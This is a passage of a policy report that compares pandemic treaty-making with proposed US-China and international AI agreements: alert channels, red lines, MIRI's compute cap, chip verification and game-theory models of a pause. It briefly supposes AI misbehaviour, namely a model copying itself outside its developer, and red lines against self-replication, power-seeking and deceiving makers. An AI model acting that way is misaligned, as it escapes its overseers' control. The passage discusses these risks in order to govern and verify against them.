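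The damage to the WHO's authority is harder to measure. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave too, but there has been no mass withdrawal, and no government voted against the Pandemic Agreement. WSWS (2025), a socialist news site hostile to the withdrawal, reported that the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., accused the WHO in a recorded message to the assembly of being under Chinese influence and said that it had "doubled down with the Pandemic Agreement". The absence of the United States matters most for vaccine sharing, because Moderna and Pfizer are American companies. They could still sign contracts with the WHO, but the US government will not have committed to letting them deliver.

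### A poor result, or a quick one?

Many of the failures of 2020 and 2021 could happen again, which supports the view that the crisis produced little. Most governments ignored the WHO's alert, and states have responded by adding a higher level of alert. The WHO still cannot enter a country without permission, and governments that hide their travel restrictions still face no penalty. Vaccine sharing depends on an annex that does not exist. States did repair the rules on certificates and on coordination between ministries, which require little of them.

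The opposite view is that more than 180 states have accepted binding changes to a treaty, which is rare, and that they did so quickly. How quickly depends on the comparison, which is usually with the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in the Soviet Union on 26 April 1986. The COVID-19 dates in this table run from the declaration of the PHEIC on 30 January 2020.

| Crisis | Agreement | Time to adoption | Time to entry into force |
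|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident | 5 months | 6 months |
| Chernobyl | Convention on assistance after a nuclear accident | 5 months | 10 months |
| Chernobyl | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years 2 months | 10 years 6 months |
| COVID-19 | IHR amendments | 4 years 4 months | 5 years 8 months |
| COVID-19 | Pandemic Agreement | 5 years 4 months | Not in force |

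The first two nuclear conventions after Chernobyl were unusually easy to conclude. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident, so the drafters had text to work from. Each convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, compared with 60 for the Pandemic Agreement. Their obligations were also light. The notification convention obliges a government to warn others of a radioactive release that could cross its borders, and neighbours may well detect such a release anyway, as Swedish instruments did in 1986 before the Soviet Union had admitted the accident. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which deals with how countries run their reactors, took far longer. It relies on governments reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties.

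When COVID-19 began, the International Health Regulations (IHR) already obliged states to warn of outbreaks, much as the agreements reached quickly after Chernobyl in 1986 did for nuclear accidents. States still had to make the harder decision about who would give up doses, data or control. Given that difficulty, amending the IHR in a little over four years was respectable. But the amendments passed largely because negotiators had removed or softened the proposals that would have required governments to give something up. Negotiators are still arguing over the annex to the pandemic agreement, where an exchange was unavoidable, almost seven years after the emergency began.

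After a crisis, states could perhaps agree within months on a duty to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, especially if someone had already drafted the text. Limits on what companies and states may build would require much more of them and, judging by what happened after the pandemic, could take most of a decade.

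## What would an international AI agreement enforce, and how would compliance be checked?

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits how capable an AI model a company or government may build. The United States and China have promised to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents. Some people want to go further and copy the WHO's system of alerts and emergency declarations. Others want governments to agree on tests and red lines, and the most ambitious would cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model.

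### What governments and companies have agreed so far

The US-China talks go back to a summit in Beijing in May 2026, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks them among the summit's most important results. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The two governments proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). A few days later in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up such a channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"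 dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology. It is unclear whether the dialogue then met on time, though Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he instead said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent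 says* (2026), which mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the alert channel.

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel may still be only a plan. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump spoke against global regulation of AI.

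The White House and AI companies also signed an accord of voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). All six companies are American, so the accord does not restrain developers in China.

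In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise research for governments, but their reports must be "non-prescriptive", so they cannot tell governments what to do. The United States helped to launch a network of national AI institutes in November 2024. The network's members test models together and compare methods. China was not among the ten founding members.

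None of these arrangements legally binds anyone to limit AI. The binding rules that exist come mostly from national or regional law and apply to companies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on verification, cites laws from China, the European Union and California. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and California's law applies to developers of models above 10²⁶. Both laws require developers to assess risks and report serious incidents, but neither forbids training above the threshold. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened for signature a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. The treaty binds the states that ratify it, but it exempts national security and sets no limit on a model's abilities.

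The most strongly enforced international restriction on AI is one the United States imposes alone. American law bars companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the best chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence, according to AsiaOne, and in mid-November the Commerce Department moved against Chinese customers who rent computing power in other countries. A government can impose export controls overnight without anyone else's consent, as it could with travel bans in 2020.

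### Alerts and emergency powers on the WHO's model

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide system centred on the UN, with the IHR Emergency Committee as one of its models. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work.

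To copy the IHR, governments would first have to decide which incidents to report. By the World Internet Conference's count, recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, and an alert system that passed on all of them would be useless. The IHR deal with this problem through four questions:

- Is the event's effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
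- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

A state must notify the WHO if the answer to any two of the four questions is yes. The same test could work for AI with small changes. If a developer discovers that an unreleased model has copied itself to computers outside the company, the event is unexpected and could easily cross borders, so the developer's government would have to report it. If a chatbot gives one user dangerous medical advice, the harm may be serious, but the answers to the other three questions are probably no, so the government probably wouldn't have to report it.

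An alert channel between governments needs domestic rules that make companies report incidents quickly, because a government can only pass on what it knows. California's law gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If the US government relied on such reports, its warning to China could come more than two weeks after the company found the problem.

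As the two governments have described it, the US-China channel includes no third party that could question a government about an unreported incident, as the WHO can about outbreaks. Each side would rely on what the other chose to share and on its own intelligence agencies.

An AI body with only the WHO's powers could alert every government that it considered a model dangerous, but it would have no emergency power to stop the developer from running it.

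MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would give far more power to its director-general, who could immediately tighten the limits on training or research if waiting would be dangerous. The change would last 30 days, and keeping it longer would require approval from both the United States and China. The treaty would also give its staff access to models during training, so they could detect worrying abilities or behaviour and order the developer to pause the run. An agreement that covered only alerts would not give its officials enough information to use such powers well.

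### Shared tests and red lines

Developers and government institutes test models before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Governments could agree to use the same tests, so that results from Shanghai and San Francisco could be compared. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected would be a step towards this. Such cooperation is difficult even within one country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that earlier in the year Anthropic and OpenAI nearly reached an agreement to stress-test each other's public models.

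A red line is an action that no AI system may take, or an ability that no developer may let a system gain. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists proposed five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed an appeal asking governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

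Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, combines tests and red lines in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs and enforceable restrictions. For example, they might agree that a model that could take over a power grid without human help must not run outside a secure laboratory. If a test showed this ability, the developer would have to stop, and nobody would need to negotiate during the emergency. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that independent auditors could check whether companies follow constraints on how they develop and release models. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the required tests and acted on the results.

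Tests have two weaknesses as the basis of a treaty. First, a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found how to bring it out. Second, developers can test a model only after they have trained at least part of it. MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. The researchers fear that by the time a test detects the most dangerous abilities, the developer may have lost control of the model or someone may have stolen it.

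Governments would also have to trust the tester. Like the EU's COVID certificate, a certificate for an AI model could prove who issued it but not that the test was done honestly. To verify that, foreign experts would have to examine the model themselves, which its owner would resist for fear of losing trade secrets.

The agreement that Bessent announced in November is in effect a red line, since it rules out major military operations that no human has approved. It is also very hard to check, and for now each country has only the other's word that it is complying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, finds that verifying detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons faces severe political obstacles. An army would have to show its rival how its weapons make decisions.

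### MIRI's proposed cap on training

A limit on compute avoids the need to predict what a model will be able to do. The idea predates MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In one milder version, discussed in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but would not prohibit any run that met those conditions.

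*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed proposal. It sets these limits:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ in further training of a model that existed before the agreement | Prohibited |

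The cap is one-tenth of the EU's threshold and one-hundredth of California's. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, partly because developers have published many of them and nobody could take them back.

The draft also limits how many chips anyone may own without monitoring, because a group of chips can reach any total if it runs for long enough. The time a training run takes is:

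T = C / (n × r × u)

C is the number of operations, n is the number of chips, r is the number of operations each chip can perform per second, and u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. At half speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴. A thousand would reach the cap in 12 days. The draft therefore sets the limit for unmonitored clusters at the equivalent of 16 H100s. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own them.

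Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, governments would have to find every larger cluster and place it in a declared facility. Large data centres could keep their locations and owners. A university with 50 chips in a basement might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Chip factories could keep operating only under monitoring, and members could not normally sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. This limit on sales would give countries a reason to join, much as access to European travellers encouraged countries to adopt the EU's COVID certificate.

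The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The draft cites an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year:

C(t) = C₀ / 3ᵗ

C₀ is the compute an ability needs today, and t is the number of years from now. An ability that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 10²² after a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could then reach it in a week without telling the authorities. To keep the same control, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 to about five after one year, and to less than one after three. MIRI would therefore ban research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, while allowing work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Its researchers acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea.

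The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, and each would have a veto. Other powerful states might join the council later. Under the draft, members would first respond to a country that broke the rules or refused to join with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its development of superintelligence. Putting chips in known places would also make them easier to disable.

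The draft also addresses when the limits should end, a question that governments copying one another's lockdowns had not settled. Possible conditions include several years of success in solving problems with keeping AI systems under control, and broad agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence. Its researchers leave the details open and expect a halt might have to last for decades.

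### Checking a limit on compute, step by step

Under MIRI's draft, each government would first give the agreement's technical staff a register of its large clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of their chips. The government would update the register at least every 90 days, announce any chip transfer 14 days in advance and let officials witness the destruction of old chips.

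Inspectors would then compare the register with other records. AI chips are easier to count than most goods because TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones and two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory they need. In simplified form, the accounts balance if:

chips declared = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips destroyed

Suppose manufacturers' records show that a country has bought a million chips, and it has not exported any or made its own. It declares that it holds 940,000 and has certificates showing that another 20,000 were destroyed. Its government has to explain what happened to the remaining 40,000. The missing chips may be in a warehouse or a secret data centre, and inspectors cannot tell which from the accounts.

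American export controls already create a need for such checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be ready in about a year to confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is, that the buyer is legitimate and that nobody is using the chip for a prohibited purpose. American officials, the exporters or accredited auditors could run the checks, and the same methods might later help to monitor an international agreement.

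To find undeclared data centres, governments would look for large buildings and heavy electricity use. MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, uses the same number but warns that it rests on a single analysis and that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough.

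Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out how the chips are being used. Running a finished model for customers is called inference, and the draft permits it for existing models. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data with one another than inference does, so inspectors could connect the chips with slow cables, which would make large-scale training impractical but still allow inference. They could also measure electricity use and heat.

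Rerunning some of the work would give stronger evidence. The operator would record everything the chips had done, and inspectors would repeat a random sample to see if they got the same results. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors repeat k of them, the chance that they catch at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding one. But inspectors can't sample work that the operator never recorded. To address this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a way to register the data that passes in and out of a cluster, without requiring both countries to trust the same processor. The Oxford report suggests that rival governments protect secrets by building a data centre that each has verified, where they could analyse sensitive records without seeing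 each other's code.

Physical inspections would back up these methods. Under the draft, a training run between the two thresholds could not start until an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, had approved it in writing. They could examine the code and data but not take copies away. The draft also provides for challenge inspections, in which officials visit a suspicious site at another country's request. The Executive Council, which generally decides by consensus, would approve these visits. If that rule also applied to inspections on members' own territory, the United States or China could block a visit to its own secret laboratory. The WHO's experts similarly needed China's permission to enter Wuhan.

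Cameras and chip registers reveal little about research, because a new training method may begin as a few pages of mathematics. Inspectors would have to learn about it from people. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview many of them. It would also offer whistleblowers rewards, protection and safe ways to report. The closure of Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory after he released the coronavirus sequence suggests why protection matters, and a researcher who exposed a secret AI project would probably risk much more.

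### How ready are these methods?

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers divide verification into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They note that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing with officials and companies.

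Oversight, which gives inspectors and auditors access to sites, staff and records, is the most mature way to check compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear facilities with inspectors, more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals. Avellar and Grunewald's one-year estimate applies mainly to checks of this kind. Governments could start these checks soon if they were willing to let foreign inspectors and auditors in.

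Proof-based methods would presumably check that a computation was what its owner declared, by rerunning it or using other technical evidence. Researchers have designed such systems, but nobody has yet tested one in a large commercial data centre against a government determined to cheat.

Methods that depend on new infrastructure, such as chips that report how their owners use them, will probably take the longest. MIRI's draft cites a 2024 estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. MIRI's researchers saw little progress in the following year. Manufacturers would then have to produce the new chips or modify old ones, which might take another year or more.

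The verification methods that governments could use first are also the most intrusive. Until better hardware exists, an agreement would need many foreign inspectors in private data centres. With that hardware, inspectors could visit less often and would see fewer secrets. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten methods, and some of them, such as satellite surveillance, don't need the suspected country's permission. These can find large buildings but reveal little about the software inside.

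Interest in faster progress on verification is growing. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025), from a UN advisory board, makes a similar case for investment, arguing that trusted and confidential checks could reduce the danger of an arms race.

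### What checks cannot do

Even good verification of declared chips would leave some risks. Small clusters are harder to find than large ones, and a government could help its own companies evade detection. If developers discovered a way to build powerful models with very little compute, counting chips would stop being useful. The draft's designers think their methods would have been adequate in 2025 but might become inadequate if governments delayed.

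Verification also creates risks. Inspectors might steal commercial or military secrets, and a government could use the tools to spy on researchers or control what citizens do with computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that others could misuse verification methods or use studies of them to evade detection. MIRI's researchers accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that a private company in control of superintelligence would threaten freedom more.

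Detecting a breach does not stop it. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open what should happen after inspectors find a violation, and how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was policing its own companies. Sanctions by both countries might persuade a smaller state to comply. If one of the two broke the agreement, no higher authority could punish it, and the other could mainly respond by imposing sanctions, sabotaging the project or resuming its own development. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological risks and on exports, is right to treat enforcement as a separate design problem from verification.

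### The pandemic and AI compared

During the pandemic, governments enforced rules on people far more strictly than the WHO could enforce the IHR on states, so the table separates the two. It also separates existing AI arrangements from those MIRI proposes. National AI laws work somewhat like lockdown rules, because a government applies them to companies under its own authority. The US-China channel is closer to the IHR, although it has only two members and no treaty. MIRI's draft would give international inspectors more power over states than any pandemic rule did, and the US and China would both have to accept it.

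| | COVID-19 rules for people | IHR rules for states | AI rules in late 2026 | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules restrict | Leaving home, gathering and crossing borders | Travel and trade measures stricter than WHO advice, unless they meet certain conditions | Mainly chip sales to China, under American law | Large training runs, unmonitored chip clusters and some research |
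| Who is bound | Residents, travellers and businesses | 196 states | Companies, under national or regional law | Member states, which must control their companies |
| What others can observe | Streets, venues and borders, but rarely private homes | Border closures, but often not early outbreaks | Large data centres and released models, but little of the work inside | Declared chips and their use, but not every small cluster or new idea |
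| Who checks | Police, health officials and sometimes neighbours | States themselves, with questions from the WHO | Regulators, company auditors and intelligence agencies | American and Chinese inspectors, joint technical staff and intelligence agencies |
| What follows a breach | Warnings, fines or detention | Requests for an explanation, with no penalty | Fines or prosecution under some laws, but no agreed penalty between states | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |

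## Where does the comparison between COVID-19 and AI break down?

The case for an "AI lockdown" compares AI today to COVID-19 in early 2020, when governments could not tell who was infected and so kept nearly everyone apart. Developers would stop making more capable systems until researchers could tell safe ones from unsafe ones, and governments would then lift the restrictions gradually as testing improved. A halt might do more harm than lockdowns did, because it would delay new medicines and economic growth. Supporters reply that a halt could prevent human extinction and that, unlike a catastrophe, it can be reversed if it proves to be a mistake.

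Katja Grace argues in *AI pause* (2026) that waiting for proof of danger is risky because AI would keep advancing while governments worked out how to stop it. She also thinks that pausing once would make it easier to pause again. One reader doubted this because, after the political fights over COVID-19 restrictions, countries might be less prepared for a pandemic than they were in 2020. Another replied that lockdowns became unpopular because they disrupted everyone's life, which a halt to AI research would not do.

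This is good advice for a single decision-maker facing an unknown danger, but no government decides for the whole world. A government that restricts AI also does not get the same benefit as one that closes its schools.

### A lockdown and an AI pause between two states

A small model with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose two neighbouring states are each deciding whether to lock down. A lockdown does 3 units of harm to the state that imposes it, but prevents 5 units of harm at home and 1 next door, because fewer infected travellers cross the border. Economists call this effect on another country a cross-border externality. *Multi-country collaboration in responding to global infectious disease threats* gives the example of vaccination in one country preventing variants that would cause disease elsewhere.

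Now suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to pause AI development. A state that pauses loses 3 in benefits. If it pauses alone, it loses 4 more because its rival gets ahead, and the rival gains 4. Each gains B in safety only if both pause, because a dangerous system built in either country threatens both. The table shows one state's payoff in each case.

| Who restricts | Lockdown | AI pause, B = 6 | AI pause, B = 10 |
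|---|---|---|---|
| Both states | 5 + 1 − 3 = 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Only this state | 5 − 3 = 2 | −3 − 4 = −7 | −3 − 4 = −7 |
| Only the other state | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If its neighbour locks down, a state gets a payoff of 3 by locking down too and 1 by staying open. If its neighbour stays open, the state gets 2 by locking down and 0 by staying open. Locking down is better by 2 in both cases, so neither government needs a promise from the other before doing it.

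With B = 6, an AI pause works the opposite way, as a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival pauses, a state gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If the rival continues, the state gets −7 by pausing and 0 by continuing. Each state therefore continues whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 0 instead of the 3 they would each have got if both had paused.

With B = 10, a state whose rival pauses gets 7 by pausing and only 4 by continuing. If the rival continues, pausing still brings −7. The best choice now depends on what the state expects. If q is the probability that the rival pauses, the average results are:

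pausing: q(B − 3) − 7(1 − q)

continuing: 4q

Pausing is better for a government when q, the probability that its rival pauses, is greater than 7/B. If B is 10, the government should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 70% likely to pause. If B is 20, the threshold is 35%. If B is 7 or less, pausing is never better, even if the government is certain its rival will pause.

A government that sees little danger in AI sees little safety to gain from a joint pause. But even a badly frightened government will continue developing AI if it is sure that its rival will. Verification can make each side more confident that the other has stopped by giving it evidence.

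Checks can also reduce the gain from cheating, because a secret project that inspectors discover within weeks will have only a small lead. If the 4 in the model falls to 1 for both sides, the threshold drops from 7/B to 4/B. That is 40% when B = 10 and 67% when B = 6, so a pause becomes possible even in the second case, where the old threshold was above 100%. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same argument about real agreements. It also warns that an agreement relying only on verification could become unstable if a state believed that a sudden sprint would give it a decisive advantage.

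### What more detailed models find

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for RAND, an American research organisation. In their model two countries choose between cautious and accelerated development of AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. They face a prisoner's dilemma if:

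(0.5 − x)(A − S) > c

Suppose two countries are racing to develop AI, and finishing first is worth 100 while finishing second is worth 20. If one accelerates and the other stays cautious, the cautious country still wins a quarter of the time. Accelerating against a cautious rival then brings an average gain of 20, before counting the harm that both countries expect if either accelerates. If they expect less than 20 in harm, both accelerate. If they expect more, both can stay cautious, provided that each believes the other will.

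*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The paper's formulas can be applied to two equally advanced states when the winner takes the whole prize and there is fairly little uncertainty about the technology. If one state pauses, the other does better to pause too once losing control would be about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Pausing while the rival races makes sense only once losing control would be about nine times as bad. Between those values, each state's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to pause. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the formulas are easy to check.

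*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the threshold more simply. If the outcome where neither side builds the technology has a value of 0, a joint pause can hold when the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is how bad doom would be. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, any probability above 10% is enough. One reader objected that leaders may not weigh the outcomes this way, because a politician who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may think that winning means living almost for ever.

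*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes to the opposite conclusion, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any state that pauses alone becomes less secure. It treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a later one. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, racing to build it would itself raise the risks of war and loss of control. The two papers agree on most of the logic but disagree about how heavily governments weigh loss of control, a disputed future danger, against defeat by a rival, a familiar present one, and no model can settle that disagreement.

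Dario Amodei of Anthropic earlier dismissed a pause as infeasible, but his position now resembles that of a player in the B = 10 game. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he supports a pause in frontier AI development only as part of a global freeze that others can verify and that includes China. *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that he called the chances of this "very low" but added, "we should try."

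The lockdown half of the model can also be challenged. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) argues that controlling a virus is a weakest-link game, in which the least careful country determines how safe everyone is. In laboratory versions, each player picks a number from 1 to 7. If everyone picks 7, each earns 130, but a player who picks 7 when someone else picks 1 earns only 10. Picking 1 earns 70 whatever the others pick. As groups repeat the game, the average choice falls below 2.

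If lockdowns had been a weakest-link game, governments would have hesitated to close before their neighbours committed to doing the same. Most closed in March 2020 without that commitment, so the first wave fits the simple model better. The weakest-link game better describes the attempt to eliminate a disease everywhere. Lockdowns also became harder to bear. *Research on International Cooperative Governance of the COVID-19* describes a tragedy of the commons, in which each country reopens early to help its economy and adds to infections across its region. In the simple model, this happens if the cost of a lockdown rises from 3 to 5.5. A state then loses 0.5 by locking down alone, but each gains 0.5 if both do. A long lockdown can therefore become a prisoner's dilemma as well.

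### Visible deaths and disputed forecasts

By March 2020, governments could count COVID-19 deaths every day and see what had happened to hospitals in northern Italy. Nobody has a comparable count for the dangers of advanced AI, and even the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI disagree about how serious those dangers are. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio expect serious danger, while Yann LeCun expects much less.

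Such disagreement alone could prevent a joint pause. If one government puts B at 10 and the other at 6, the less worried one will continue, and the more worried one, knowing this, will continue too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks the same way, and conclude that cooperation needs a shared assessment as well as checks.

But most countries that closed in March 2020 had no COVID-19 deaths of their own. Their governments acted on news from abroad and on forecasts, so a government can impose restrictions before anyone at home has died. Concern about AI is also widespread. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Roussel and colleagues add that governments have held summits and set up safety institutes since 2023, and infer that states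 increasingly fear losing control. This reading is generous, because the same governments have kept encouraging their companies to build more powerful systems.

### Profit and military power

A country gains no advantage over others by letting more of its people catch a virus, but AI offers enormous rewards to whoever keeps developing it. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth up to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy. When Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option of pausing AI development, it was preparing to sell shares to the public and was valued at almost $1 trillion (Fortune, 2026).

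A company that stopped alone would give up those rewards and probably slow nobody else down. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute asking all laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but no laboratory paused. According to Lawfare, this was because each laboratory doubted that the others would follow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the text behind the company's June announcement, says that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. According to Quartz (2026), the company also thinks that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and that the temptation to cheat quietly would be large.

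These rewards shrink if nobody can control the technology, since a state gains nothing from winning with a system that turns against it. Governments have also restricted profitable technologies. Many limited nuclear power, and opposition from scientists and campaigners has stopped much research on deliberately cooling the climate. But neither technology would have given a country new abilities on the scale of an army, so these cases are weak evidence that governments would restrict AI.

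Some narrower rules might not require any sacrifice. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that states will not give up an advantage on faith, but will keep rules that benefit them whatever their rivals do. It proposes human approval for any use of lethal force, and crisis lines between the major powers. In the model's terms, these have the payoffs of a lockdown. That is convincing for crisis lines but less so for human approval, because a general whose enemy's weapons react in seconds may think that waiting for approval means losing.

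### How would an AI pause end?

Governments that locked down in March 2020 did not know when they could stop. As late as August, Caparrós and Finus wrote that nobody knew when a vaccine would arrive, or whether one ever would. But few people disputed that an end to the emergency would mean fewer deaths, free hospital beds and, eventually, immunity. Laboratories had designed a test for the virus by mid-January 2020, so health authorities mainly had to produce enough of it, whereas nobody has yet invented a test that can show an AI system to be safe.

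Dawn reports Anthropic's view that a pause needs rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who oversees it. Existing proposals differ widely on what should lift it. US Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement would keep a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

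A pause on AI could end on a fixed date, which is easy to check but may come before anyone has solved the problem. Scientific agreement is a better reason to restart, but it may never come. In *The possibility of an indefinite pause*, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end. One reader of Grace's post compared such a pause to nuclear power, and argued that an agency created to prevent a technology has no reason ever to allow it. Curini also suspected that pandemic committees had slowed reopening. Supporters of a pause could answer this worry by having the pause expire unless governments vote to renew it. The WHO's temporary recommendations also expire unless renewed.

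A pause may also become harder to hold as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. At the start of a pause, a follower that kept going after the leader stopped would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as the gap closes. This gives the leader time to respond if it discovers cheating. But computing power keeps doubling every six months in the model, so after two years of a joint pause, a follower that cheated would need less than six months to catch up.

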